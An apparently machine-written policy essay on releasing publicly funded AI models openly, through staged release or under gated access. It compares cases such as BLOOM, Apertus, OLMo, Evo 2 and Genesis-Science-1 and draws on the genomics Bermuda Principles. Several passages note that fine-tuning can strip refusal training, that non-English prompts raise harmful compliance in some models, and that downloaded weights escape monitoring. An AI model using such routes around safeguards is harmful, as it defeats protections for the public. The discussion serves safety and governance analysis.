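# Should publicly funded AI models be released openly? Open weights, staged release and gated access

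## What counts as a publicly funded model, and what can be released

A publicly funded AI model is one whose training relied substantially on public grants, public computing time or publicly funded data. Suppose a university team has trained a language model on a European public supercomputer. It applied for machine time under EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025), in which Europe's joint supercomputing body invites scientific AI work, including foundation models (large models, trained on broad data, that other people adapt to their own tasks). The finished model is a very large file of numbers, and someone has to decide who may have it. The team could post the file on a public website. It could give the file to a few partner laboratories, wait to hear what they find, and post it later. Or it could keep the file and let people send questions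 to the model through a web page.

A team that withholds a model file can still release it later, but it cannot take the file back once it is posted. Funders and universities may not want every team to make this decision alone, so they could set a default, a release rule that applies unless someone shows reason for an exception. The main candidates are open weights, staged release and gated access, all of which depend on what a team can release.

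### What a stranger can do with each part

A model's weights are numbers, stored in a file, that determine what output the model produces for a given input, such as a question. Training sets their values by running the model on a great many examples and adjusting the weights along the way. Anyone with the weights and the code to run them can run, copy and alter the model.

NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, identifies three consequences of publishing weights. People can customise the model in ways its developer never planned. The developer can no longer monitor users or revoke their access. Users can also run the model on their own machines, which lets a hospital keep patient data in-house but also hides any misuse. Removing the file from a website does little once copies exist. The French company Mistral AI published one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing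 protocol designed to have no central control.

Customising usually means fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new data. It takes far less computing power and skill than training from scratch, so a small group can teach a model a language its makers neglected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that fine-tuning can also undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. Other changes need no new data. Quantization, for instance, stores each weight less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller machine.

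There are two kinds of code. Deployment code runs the model, and the weights are of little use without it. Training code prepares the data and trains the model, so outsiders can use it to check how the team worked and, given data and enough computing time, build a similar model. This assumes the code runs, but Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Release* that code which depends on an organisation's private software libraries is largely useless to anyone outside.

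Outsiders can search released training data for personal records, copyrighted books, or test questions that would have inflated the model's scores. Often, though, the team has no right to share the data. For such cases, the G7 digital ministers (2026) offer a substitute, which is a full description of where the data came from, how the developers selected and filtered it, and where outsiders can get the parts available to them. Documentation more generally, such as evaluation results, intended uses and known faults, helps outsiders judge whether the model suits a purpose. Detailed documentation also helps anyone who wants to reproduce the model, for good or harmful purposes.

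With hosted access, people use the model on the provider's computers and never receive the weights. They may use it through a chat page or an API, which lets their own software send requests to the model. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can do: monitor use, limit its rate, revoke access, update the safeguards, investigate abuse, or shut the model down. A host can do none of this to a copy that someone has downloaded. But a host can also change the model without notice, so a scientist who repeats a January experiment in March may be testing a different model.

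Each part of a model can be released separately, so the word "open" alone doesn't specify what has been released. The G7 ministers proposed four labels in May 2026. The most open, "Open Source AI with Open Data", means weights, code and full training data under a licence without restrictions. "Open Source AI" allows a description in place of data that the developer cannot legally or technically share. "Open Weights AI" includes only weights and deployment code, and "Weights Available AI" means the same package under a licence that restricts use, for example to non-commercial work. In the more common usage, which is looser and simpler for discussing who gets the model, open weights are weights that anyone may download, whether or not the training data and code come with them.

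### Having the file and being able to use it

Even if a team releases everything, other people need hardware that can hold the model. Solaiman and colleagues estimated what this would cost for Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta with 405 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 810 gigabytes. The graphics processors they priced hold 80 gigabytes each, so running it takes at least eleven, which cost roughly $300,000 at early-2025 prices, excluding servers and electricity. Storing each weight in one byte lowers the cost to about $200,000. A model with 7 billion weights, which is closer to what a university might train, needs about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight and fits on a single good graphics card.

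So openness and usability are different properties. A schoolteacher can start using a closed model through a hosted chat page in a minute, while an open file of 810 gigabytes is of no direct use to most people or university departments. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that open models need public infrastructure to run them, since only a few actors can currently pay for training and deployment. A funder that releases weights gives people permission to use the model, but they can use it only if someone pays for the hardware to run it.

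### Open weights, staged release, gated access

*Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) divides any access decision into which part of the model is offered, what people may do with it (query it, inspect it, fine-tune it), and which group gets access. These distinctions are useful for comparing open weights, staged release and gated access.

Under an open-weights default, everyone gets the weights and may do with them whatever the licence permits, as soon as the developer publishes.

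Staged release widens access in steps, each taken after a set time or once the model passes a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes release to progressively larger groups of people, while NTIA describes the gradual release of information and components. A team could do both, beginning with a hosted version for fifty testers and ending with a public download. It could also stop partway if a test went badly, so staged release does not always end in open weights.

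Gated access is limited to users who meet stated conditions, and it covers two arrangements that people often confuse. In a gated download, the user signs an agreement and receives the weights. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines gated release this way, as disclosing weights to approved parties under contractual terms. The provider may then have a legal claim against a user who breaks the agreement, but it has no technical control over the copy. In gated hosted access, the provider checks who the users are, keeps the weights, and can monitor use and revoke access.

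Gated access also varies widely in strictness. The download page for the Swiss model *Apertus 1.5* (2026) records that the user has agreed to an acceptable-use policy, which is very close to open weights in practice. A much stricter gate might have a committee read each applicant's research plan.

### Where the public money comes in

A grant pays for people, equipment or cloud bills, usually in return for a described piece of research. Public supercomputing centres donate computing time that would otherwise be very expensive. Public data may be a national library's scanned newspapers, or DNA sequences that publicly funded laboratories deposited over decades. In procurement, a ministry buys or commissions a model, and the contract determines who holds the weights.

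The public's influence over a model depends on how it contributed. A ministry that commissions a model can write its requirements into the contract, while librarians who scanned newspapers may never learn that someone trained a model on the scans.

Most projects mix public and private resources. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), an interview study of fourteen open AI projects, reports that the BigScience workshop trained its language model BLOOM on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, with more than a thousand volunteers and between 12 and 45 full-time staff from the company Hugging Face. BLOOM counts as a public model if judged by its computing time, but much less clearly if judged by who paid its staff. Public machines also take private users. LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, offers free time to public and private organisations, "mainly for publicly funded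 research", and directs other industrial users to a paid service, according to its *Access calls for AI Factories*.

Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026), in *Open Science, Closed Models*, read the funding statements of 104,226 scientific papers that cite foundation models. They found that public funders alone supported 36.8% of the papers, public and private funders together 12.2%, and private funders alone 2.6%, so about a quarter of the papers with any public money also had private money. They could identify no funder for the remaining 48.3%, mostly because the papers did not name one. These figures describe research that cites or uses models, and the funding mix for training the models themselves may well be different. A release rule would still need decisions about how to classify funders, as this study did when it counted philanthropic foundations as private and universities as public.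 The rule would also need to define how large a public share is "substantial", which the study did not have to do and for which there is no agreed figure.

### What public money might change

A private company may ordinarily keep what it makes. People give several reasons why a publicly funded team might stand differently.

One argument for open release is that taxpayers have a claim on what they paid for. Some developers share this view. In *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, a developer at the National Library of Norway explains why it releases everything it is allowed to: "We are paid by the government, and so we should do that." A developer at the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS makes a similar point about a model that took 800,000 hours of publicly funded processor time.

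The claim was made earlier in the campaign for free access to journal articles. *Public underwriting of research and open access* (2014) presents it as a bargain in which the public underwrites research and can require the results in return. Peter Suber, a leading advocate of open access, considered objections to the idea in the SPARC Open Access Newsletter's *The taxpayer argument for open access* (2003) and found that it needs to be stated carefully. The popular version is that taxpayers should not pay twice for the same thing, but a grant pays for the research, while a subscription pays for what the journal adds. (The slogan "access to publicly-funded research" drew a similar complaint in The Scholarly Kitchen's *OA rhetoric, economics, and the definition of research* (2011).) Suber thought the argument was stronger as a demand that governments spend tax money in the public interest.

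Suber also asked why one country's taxpayers should provide access for the whole world. At the time, Canada gave its own residents free use of fifteen government-supported journals and charged everyone else. Suber answered that shutting foreigners out requires passwords and checks. If these cost more than they bring in, taxpayers are better off letting everyone in; if they bring in more, the taxpayer argument gives no reason to object to them. With AI models, one more download of the weights costs the provider almost nothing, but one more user of a hosted model takes up processor time that somebody pays for. By Suber's reasoning, a country could therefore consistently offer its weights to the world and its hosted service only to residents.

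Scientists also expect to be able to check and repeat each other's work, a norm that applies whether or not taxpayers care. Trišović and Sivaloganathan observe that a paper can meet every existing openness requirement, with its data deposited and its code public, even when nobody can download or rerun the model central to its analysis.

The state also has a duty to protect the public. A government that funds a model also runs the police and the health service, and it would be strange for one ministry to pay for something that another must guard against. The G7 ministers' document largely favours openness, but it lists dual-use concerns (for example, the same ability could serve medicine or weapons) and security weaknesses among the factors to consider. How much weight these deserve depends on the model.

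### Norms, funding conditions and laws

People who say that a public model "must" be open, or must not be, can mean three things that differ in whom they bind.

The clearest written norm here is the OECD's *Recommendation on Access to Research Data from Public Funding*, adopted in 2006 and revised by the organisation's council in January 2021. Under it, governments should make research data as openly accessible as possible, but may restrict access for legitimate private, public and community interests. According to Thorley's *Access to Research Data from Public Funding*, OECD recommendations have no legal force, though members give them great moral weight. The revision added models and, according to ARDC's *Leveraging Sensitive Data with Federated Machine Learning* (2021), extended coverage from fully publicly funded research to research with only partial public funding. That would seem to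 include the university team's work. But the OECD's summary refers to "bespoke" models that are essential for interpreting research data, a description that fits a climate model more easily than a general-purpose language model.

A funding condition binds whoever takes the money. One research call from the EU's Horizon Europe programme, listed on CORDIS, says that grant-holders should offer their foundation models to scientists as open models, with source code and where possible the training data, "unless justified otherwise". Openness is therefore the default, and a team that wants an exception has to justify it. Computing centres set conditions too. *Sample Agreements*, an archived page from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, gave users a choice between publishing their results in the open literature and paying the full cost of keeping them private. The wording does not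 settle whether a journal article would satisfy that condition if the weights were not released. For the team with the European machine time, EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Factories* says only that participation conditions depend on the specific call, so the team would have to check the terms it accepted.

Section 105 of the US Copyright Act places works that federal employees produce in their jobs in the public domain, but not works by grant-holders or contractors. The rule removes copyright but does not require an agency to publish anything, so an agency can keep a model's weights private even when they are in the public domain.

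## How publicly funded models have been released so far

Nearly all of the best-known publicly funded teams eventually let anyone download their models' weights, though some took longer than others and some attached restrictions. Only a few seem to have released the weights because a funder asked.

### BLOOM and GPT-SW3

The BigScience workshop published BLOOM in July 2022. With 176 billion weights, it was one of the largest language models then available for the public to download. France subsidised the project's time on the Jean Zay supercomputer, and Tan and colleagues report that its national research centre, the CNRS, also supported the project. The contributors came from 66 countries and 250 organisations, according to *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, so no single employer was clearly in a position to dictate the release.

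BigScience released BLOOM under a licence it wrote itself, a Responsible AI Licence (RAIL). Anyone may download the weights, but the licence forbids certain uses, such as giving medical advice or making fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights. Anyone who shares the model or an altered version must impose the same restrictions. Under the G7's labels, this licence would make BLOOM "Weights Available AI" rather than open source. Since BigScience cannot monitor downloaded copies, the restrictions probably mainly affect users who want to obey them, such as a hospital whose lawyers read the terms. BigScience also tested the model for social bias in English and French, which is useful, but we can learn little from those tests about what a hostile user could do with it.

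AI Sweden, Sweden's national centre for applied AI, was more cautious with GPT-SW3, a family of models for Swedish and the other Nordic languages. Tan and colleagues list GPT-SW3 among the European models trained mainly on public computing grants. At first people had to apply for the weights, and AI Sweden looked for Nordic organisations that could test the models and report back. It later let anyone download them.

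Of these cases, this one comes closest to staged release. But it is unclear what AI Sweden learned from the applicants, or whether any finding would have led it to keep the application requirement. If none would have, the first stage gave AI Sweden feedback and some extra time but did not serve as a safety check on open release.

### Apertus and OpenEuroLLM

Two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The release included the training data and training code (Mozilla, *The State of Open Source AI*, 2026). Companies that publish weights rarely publish these as well. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, asks for an account of the training data. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in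 August 2026 and found that none provided one.

Apertus is available under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence, alongside its acceptable-use policy. Version 1.5 followed in 2026. The Public AI Inference Utility, a non-profit that pools donated computing power from several countries, hosts Apertus for free public use, which partly solves the problem of who pays to run an open model. Tan and colleagues describe the utility as the model's primary deployer.

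Elsewhere in Europe, governments divided their computing time among separate projects. Finnish, French, Italian, Norwegian and Swedish teams each trained a model for their own language on public machines. According to Tan and colleagues, none had enough computing power to build a frontier model. European projects have since moved towards shared multilingual models. The largest is OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 institutions that the EU co-funds to develop fully open models.

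OpenEuroLLM recently obtained more than 10 million GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) on four European supercomputers, over twelve times the 800,000 used for the Fraunhofer model. So far OpenEuroLLM has released mainly small baseline models, which serve as reference points for later work, so it has yet to make its main release decisions.

### SEA-LION in Singapore

Singapore's national programme shows how a funder can lose control of the licence. AI Singapore, which the country's National Research Foundation supports, trained its first SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages from scratch and released them in 2023 under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. For later versions, it took open-weight models from Meta, Google and Alibaba and trained them further on regional languages. This is much cheaper than training from scratch and produces a stronger model.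 But the original developer's licence still applies, so a SEA-LION model built on Meta's Llama is subject to Meta's terms. A government that wanted all its models to be fully open would have to rule out some of the cheapest ways to build a good model.

AI Singapore also helped build SEA-HELM, a public test suite for models that work in Southeast Asian languages. Safety is one of its five parts.

### OLMo and the National Science Foundation

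The clearest funding terms come from the United States. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, released its first OLMo language model in 2024, with weights, data and code. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) agreed to put $75 million into a "fully open suite" of models that Ai2 would build for American scientists. NVIDIA, which sells the processors people use to run open models, added $77 million, so slightly more than half of the money is private.

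NSF's award abstract, *Research Infrastructure*, explains that the best language models are proprietary, so most AI scientists cannot study, experiment on or improve them. NSF therefore funds open models as it might fund a shared instrument, through a programme for projects too large for an ordinary grant and too small to be a national facility. The award runs until July 2030, and by June 2026 NSF had committed about $18 million of its share. If Ai2 stopped publishing its models, it would not be delivering what the award pays for, and the rest of the money would presumably give NSF some leverage.

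Still, the award did not make Ai2 open. Ai2 already published its models, and NSF chose to fund a laboratory that did.

Ai2 publishes an unusual amount of material with its models. It announced the Olmo 3 family in November 2025 and an update, Olmo 3.1, that December (Ai2, *Olmo 3*). *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, released with every stage of training, every data point and every checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved partway through training). Researchers can use the checkpoints to look for when a model picked up a skill or a fault, or to restart training from that point with different data.

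The computing cluster funded by the award was running by May 2026. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) lists the award's first results, including Molmo 2, which analyses images and video, and Olmo Hybrid, a language model that in some cases needs about half as much training data. Ai2 also estimates that up to 82% of a training effort can go on exploratory work rather than the final model. If that is typical, a laboratory can meet an open-weights rule by publishing only its final weights and still withhold most of what the public paid for.

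On 30 November 2026, Ai2 published Olmicro, a set of five small models ranging from 275 million to 2.7 billion weights. The models share the same design and training recipe, so researchers can compare how abilities develop at different sizes.

Ai2 tests its chat models on standard safety benchmarks, which mostly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. NSF announced no review of possible misuse with its award to Ai2, although one of the first applications it named was better prediction of protein function.

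### Scientific models

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, an intergovernmental body funded by its member states, publishes the weights of its AIFS forecasting model under a licence that requires only attribution. This was probably an easy decision, because it is hard to see how anyone could do much harm with a better weather forecast.

Evo 2 is a biological AI model trained on DNA sequences from all domains of life. Arc Institute's paper *Evo 2* (2026) calls it the largest fully open biological model at the time of its first release, in February 2025. Arc, a private non-profit, built the model with NVIDIA, and scientists from three public universities (UC Berkeley, UCSF and the University of Washington) took part. The public mainly contributed data, since most of the sequences came from public databases, so whether Evo 2 counts as publicly funded depends on whether data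 alone is enough.

To limit misuse, Arc left out of the model's training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. It aimed to make the model bad at designing such viruses, rather than to train it to refuse.

### The Genesis Mission

In November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to speed up science with AI. The executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), does not require the resulting models to be open, and most of its provisions on access are restrictive. Section 5(c) requires the energy secretary to draw up model-sharing agreements, set policies on licensing and trade secrets, and ensure "the highest standards of vetting" for people who want to use the mission's resources.

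The Department of Energy (2026) chose open weights for one family of models. It launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative in August 2026 and listed open science and reproducibility among the initiative's principles. The first model, Genesis-Science-1, is for long technical jobs such as modernising old scientific code or recovering a simulation that stopped halfway.

The public contribution to Genesis-Science-1 is hard to measure. According to Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026), the company will secure the computing power and do the training, while national laboratories will supply data, research tasks and expert judgement. Judged by computing time, this is a private model, but much of what would set it apart from Arcee's other models comes from public laboratories.

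Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) says the model will have roughly a trillion parameters and promises an open release before the end of 2026. The model does not appear to have come out by early December. The planned release consists of the weights, a technical report and public demonstrations, so it would be less open than Apertus or OLMo, which come with their training data.

Two kinds of check apply to this model, and both review what goes into it. Laboratory material has to pass the department's release review before Arcee can train on it. Outside contributions go through five "gates", which the Department of Energy (2026) lists as scientific fit, rights and handling, readiness of experts and evaluations, technical integration, and final selection. Neither check tests what a malicious user could do with the weights. A contribution that is harmless on its own may still help make the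 model good at something dangerous, and only a test of the finished model would show this.

The other safeguards apply when the model runs. Arcee is building a system that keeps the model's tools in a restricted environment, logs what the model does and leaves safety decisions to people. But anyone who downloads the weights can run them without that system. The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* acknowledges that such controls are still needed when weights are open, and leaves them to "the institution responsible for the work". A national laboratory can take on that responsibility, but someone who downloads the weights anonymously may not belong to an institution.

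Some of the mission's work is also gated. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Models Team* describes leading reasoning models tuned for the department and its nuclear security agency, and software agents built on the best models from American companies. Outside researchers use the mission's shared tools through a platform, and FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) reported in July that about 278 teams would get access to it. By October the first-year cohort had reached 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The department therefore has no single default for release, and access to a model seems to depend on its purpose and what it is built from.

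### The cases side by side

| Model | Public contribution | Funder's position on release | What outsiders can get | Licence | Safety work before release | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | Time on a French supercomputer | Unclear | Weights, code, part of the data | RAIL, with forbidden uses | Bias tests | Fine-tuned version, BLOOMZ |
| GPT-SW3 (2022) | Computing grants | Unclear | Weights | Custom | Trial use by approved applicants | Download opened to everyone |
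| SEA-LION (2023) | Singapore research funding | Unclear | Weights | MIT at first, then partly set by Meta, Google or Alibaba | Unclear | Switch to companies' base models |
| OLMo (2024) | $75 million from NSF, from 2025 | Open models are the purpose of the award | Weights, data, code, checkpoints | Apache 2.0 | Safety benchmarks | Regular new releases, all open |
| Evo 2 (2025) | Public DNA databases, some university staff | Unclear | Weights, data, code | Apache 2.0 | Some viruses left out of the data | Publication in *Nature* |
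| AIFS (2025) | Member states' contributions | The developer is itself a public body | Weights | CC BY 4.0 | Forecast accuracy | Version that gives a range of forecasts |
| Apertus (2025) | Federal universities and supercomputer | Unclear | Weights, data, code | Apache 2.0, plus a use policy | Safety benchmarks | Version 1.5 in 2026 |
| OpenEuroLLM (in progress) | EU grant and computing time | Open models are the purpose of the project | Small baseline models | Unclear | Unclear | Far more computing time |
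| Genesis-Science-1 (planned) | Data and experts from national laboratories | Open weights are stated policy | Weights, report and demonstrations, once released | None announced | Review of contributed material | Release due by the end of 2026 |

### Who chose openness, and who checked for misuse

In three of the nine cases, a public funder clearly wanted an open model. NSF and the EU paid for projects whose purpose was to produce one, and the Department of Energy announced open weights as its policy. A team funded to produce an open model has less room to argue for an exception than it would under the Horizon Europe call. None of the three appears to have published a procedure for deciding whether a finished model is too risky to release.

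In most of the other cases, the developers seem to have made the choice. BigScience wrote its own licence, AI Sweden decided when to drop its application form, and Arc decided which viruses to leave out. The terms on which governments granted computing time for BLOOM, GPT-SW3 and Apertus are harder to establish, and may have had some influence on the developers' choices.

We can't tell from these cases what share of publicly funded models are open. An open model attracts downloads and papers, while a ministry's internal model may never become public knowledge. The models tuned for the nuclear security agency, for example, would be easy to miss.

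Misuse received much less attention than openness. Only Arc clearly changed its model's capabilities in response to a specific danger. Safety work more often involved testing for bias or checking whether the model refuses harmful requests. Refusal tests are less informative for an open model than for a hosted one, because fine-tuning can remove the refusals. To assess an open release, a team would need to fine-tune the model as a hostile user might and measure how much it helps with something dangerous.

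Models can refuse harmful requests less reliably in some languages than in others. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) tested Apertus, Olmo and several companies' open models on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Some models were markedly more likely to comply when the requests were not in English, while others were not. The difference seemed to depend more on how developers had trained a model to behave than on its size. This is a particular concern for national programmes, because many of them exist to serve people who use other languages.

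Funding is part of the explanation. Tan and colleagues, who support open public models, concede that open models are often less safe than closed ones. Many are research products, and safety work needs steady funding that volunteers and small organisations may not have. They also point out that developers make important safety decisions when they choose the training data, as Arc did with viruses, well before anyone discusses release. A funder that asks about misuse only after a model is finished is too late to influence that choice.

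### How capable these models are

Most publicly funded models are well behind the frontier. Tan and colleagues, several of whom work on such projects, call the European models "still unremarkable" compared with open models from companies, such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi. Those models are themselves slightly behind the best closed ones. Mozilla, using figures from the research group Epoch AI, reports an average gap of about four months as of September 2026, so the publicly funded language models must be further behind than that. Ettinger and colleagues described Olmo 3.1 Think 32B as the strongest fully open reasoning model at its release, but they were comparing it only with models whose developers also published their data and code.

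The gap in usage is similar. In late January 2026, people were downloading Meta's Llama 3.1 8B about 6 million times a month and Olmo 3 7B about 170,000 times, according to Tan and colleagues. But publicly supported models aren't always weaker. The non-profit LAION trained openCLIP, which matches images with text, on public supercomputers in Germany and elsewhere. It equalled or beat similar closed models when it came out, and its versions have been downloaded more than 60 million times in total. LAION's models needed far less computing power than a leading language model does, which probably made it easier to match closed models using public machines.

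The gap also limits what we can learn about risk from the record. If nobody has done serious harm with BLOOM or Apertus, that may be partly because people with bad intentions could download stronger models from companies. They would have more reason to use a publicly funded model if it were the best available in some dangerous field. Such a model is more likely to be a specialised scientific one, like Evo 2, than a national chatbot, because a public laboratory may have data and expertise in its field that no company can match.

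## The case for open weights by default

The closest precedent for an open-weights default is the Human Genome Project, in which public and charitable laboratories in six countries sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003. From 1996, their main funders expected them to publish the results almost as soon as the machines produced them. How strongly this precedent supports open models depends on why the rule worked and how much a model resembles a genome.

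### The Bermuda Principles

In February 1996 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, invited about fifty scientists and officials to Bermuda to plan the sequencing of the human genome, about 99% of which remained to be done. John Sulston of the Sanger Centre in England and Robert Waterston of Washington University in St Louis proposed that laboratories release their data daily. The two had worked together to sequence much of a nematode worm's genome. In *The Bermuda Triangle*, a history based on interviews and unpublished papers, Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan (2018) trace the proposal to worm researchers, who were used to sharing data before publishing anything about it.

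Sequencing machines read DNA in short pieces, which software joined into longer stretches called assemblies. Under the Bermuda Principles, laboratories were to release assemblies of more than 1,000 DNA letters as soon as possible, ideally every day, and send finished sequence to the public databases immediately. All of it went into the public domain, so anyone could use it for any purpose. In 1997 the delegates raised the threshold to 2,000 letters, and NHGRI, the genome institute of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), gave its large sequencing centres 24 hours to release each assembly. The previous American rule had allowed six months, according to NHGRI (2003).

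The principles applied to large centres "funded for the public good". According to the text archived by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the aim was to prevent such centres from gaining "a privileged position in the exploitation and control of human sequence information". Only a handful of laboratories had the money and machines to sequence on this scale. If they had withheld each DNA sequence until they published a paper on it, they could have spent months searching it for disease genes, at public expense, before anyone else had access. Michael Morgan of the Wellcome Trust later recalled that a few groups were receiving "enormous sums of money" and were "doing it as a public service".

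The delegates also had practical reasons for daily release. It helped laboratories catch errors and avoid sequencing the same region twice. It also blocked some patents, because a patent has to cover something new and a sequence already online doesn't qualify. In the early 1990s several companies, and for a time the NIH itself, had applied for patents on gene fragments whose function nobody knew. The delegates did not oppose gene patents in general, though, and some hoped that free sequence would lead to more patentable inventions later.

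Some geneticists disliked the plan. Maynard Olson, who boycotted the meeting, thought scientists needed more than a day to find out whether a machine was working properly. Craig Venter and Mark Adams, who worked at a non-profit sequencing laboratory, argued in *Science* that nightly release might suit some centres but should not bind everyone. Sulston's side replied that the daily data were only a "prerelease", marked as incomplete, which people were free to ignore. Many centres fell short of the standard anyway. In 1997 some were releasing data only quarterly, later than the principles required but still well before publication.

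### How funders enforced the rule

The delegates endorsed the principles by a show of hands, and most had no authority to commit their governments. Laboratories followed the rule because the NIH and the Wellcome Trust, which paid for about 90% of the human sequencing, made rapid release a condition of their grants in 1996. The NIH could not ban patents outright, because US law lets grant-holders keep the rights to their inventions, so it announced that it would watch for attempts to patent large blocks of raw sequence.

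Other countries came under pressure to lift restrictions on their data. In Germany, scientists could keep new data confidential for up to six months, and the research ministry had promised a group of drug companies privileged access for three months after that. In March 1997 the heads of the two American genome programmes wrote to the ministry that they did not consider a country with such restrictions to be taking part in the Human Genome Project. André Rosenthal, who led the German sequencing, threatened to refuse a grant of nearly DM20 million unless he could publish at once. By early 1998 the ministry had lifted the restriction for its sequencing laboratories. It later told Maxson Jones and colleagues that it could not trace any patent to the privileged access.

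In 1998 the American funders and the Wellcome Trust sent a stern letter to Ken-ichi Matsubara, a leading scientist in Japan's genome programme. Japan's science agency allowed daily release but never adopted a written policy. China had to accept the daily release rule before it could join in 1999.

The centres also had reasons to watch one another. Each announced which regions it planned to sequence. From 1997 a centre could claim only about three times as much of the genome as it had released the year before, so one that held back data could claim less. At the annual meetings, delegates compared what each centre had promised with what it had delivered. Elbert Branscomb, who ran the US Department of Energy's sequencing centre, called this kind of peer pressure "punishment by public humiliation".

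An AI funder would probably have less leverage than the funders of human sequencing had. Two organisations controlled most of that money, and exclusion from the project would have hurt any laboratory in the field. Public AI teams draw on many funders in many countries, so a team that disliked one funder's terms could look for another. Supercomputing centres may have more leverage, since few universities can replace a million hours of free processor time.

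### The race with Celera

In May 1998 Venter and his partners announced a company, later named Celera Genomics, that would sequence the human genome faster and more cheaply than the public project. It planned to release data quarterly, patent some genes and charge for access to its database. The following month, members of Congress held a hearing on whether the public project was still worth funding. Francis Collins, who led the NIH's part of the project, answered partly by pointing to its daily release of data. He argued that Celera's promises did not bind the company and that its shareholders might one day decide against giving data away.

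Celera never made its quarterly releases, and most users had to buy an expensive subscription to see more than a small part of its sequence. The economist Heidi Williams later found that genes first sequenced under these restrictions attracted less follow-on research. Celera also used the public project's data in its own genome. In March 2000 the US and British governments announced that the public data would remain free worldwide. The Wellcome Trust welcomed this in the Sanger Institute's *Wellcome applauds USA and UK governments' commitment to free sequence data* (2000). Investors mistook the announcement for an attack on all gene patents, and biotechnology shares fell sharply.

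The race made the Bermuda Principles famous, but Maxson Jones and colleagues think it distorted their history. The public laboratories produced many patents, and they could have beaten Celera without releasing data every day. So the episode is good evidence for fast, unrestricted release, but not for any particular deadline. It also shows that openness does not stop a company from taking more than it gives. An AI company could likewise improve an open public model and publish nothing in return.

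### Fort Lauderdale and Toronto

Under rapid release, a team could spend years producing data and then lose the credit for the first analysis to a stranger. In 2000 NHGRI tried to reserve large-scale analyses for the producers, and by 2002 geneticists were arguing about whether public data should carry any restrictions. In January 2003 the Wellcome Trust gathered about forty of the people concerned in Fort Lauderdale, Florida.

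The Wellcome Trust's *Sharing Data from Large-scale Biological Research Projects* (2003) reports on a meeting about "community resource projects", which scientists set up specifically to create data or materials for others to use. The attendees agreed to divide responsibility for sharing among funders, producers and users. Funders should make free release a condition of the grant, ensure that it happens, and pay for the databases and upkeep. Producers should publish a description of the project at the start and then release the data immediately, without restrictions. Users should cite the source and respect the producers' wish to publish their own analysis, although nothing compels them to. The attendees expected that some users would not do so and called this "a necessary risk".

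In May 2009 a workshop in Toronto extended the approach to more kinds of biological data and gave producers clearer protection. Under the Toronto Statement, funders should require release before publication when a dataset is large, widely useful and meant as a reference, and scientists in the field support early release. A project that tests a particular hypothesis can wait until its paper comes out. Producers should publish a "marker paper" that sets out what data they will create and which analyses they plan. They may also ask for a protected period, ideally no longer than a year, in which to publish the first overall analysis. *Pig genome sequence* is a marker paper from the consortium that sequenced the genome. Participants in Toronto reported that outsiders' papers had rarely affected the producers' own publications.

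Even in genomics, immediate data release never became a universal rule. *Toward unrestricted use of public genomic data* noted in 2019 that some agencies required it while others let scientists keep data private until they published.

The idea of a community resource project applies easily to AI. The National Science Foundation's award to Ai2 pays for one, since the OLMo models are meant for other scientists to use. A doctoral student's experimental model is not a community resource, so a funder that followed the geneticists would let the student wait until the paper is published before releasing it. An open-weights default for every publicly funded model would therefore go further than the precedent.

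### The public has paid

Advocates of open models include Tan and colleagues, the Open Source Initiative and Mozilla. Their simplest argument is "public money, public AI", which echoes the European free-software campaigners' slogan "Public Money? Public Code!" Public Knowledge's *Public AI White Paper* (2024) makes a fuller version of this argument and calls for universal access to certain AI capabilities, public control over development and "permanent public goods".

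Peter Suber's objections to the taxpayer argument apply here too, since paying for research does not automatically entitle people to everything it produces. The Bermuda delegates had a better reason for release, because public money had given a few groups an advantage that nobody else could obtain, and release shared it with everyone. OpenEuroLLM is in a similar position. Few university departments will ever get 10 million GPU-hours, so if the consortium kept its models to itself, European taxpayers would have bought twenty institutions an advantage over all the others.

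Open weights also protect the public if a developer is sold or decides to stop sharing its models. *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026), from the École normale supérieure in Paris, recommends safeguards to keep publicly funded assets in the public interest after an acquisition or restructuring. A contract can do some of this, but someone has to enforce it, whereas a model that thousands of people have downloaded stays available regardless. Tan and colleagues give two commercial examples of the danger: Alibaba withdrew the free version of its programming tool Qwen Code in April 2026, and Meta is reportedly ending its Llama family and moving towards closed models. Nobody can recall open weights once they are released, which is a large part of their appeal for a harmless model but alarming if the model is dangerous.

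### Reproducible results and outside scrutiny

Hosted models can change without notice, and Tan and colleagues add that scientists often cannot check whether the version they are testing is the one the public uses. With downloaded weights, another laboratory can run the same file years later and check the result.

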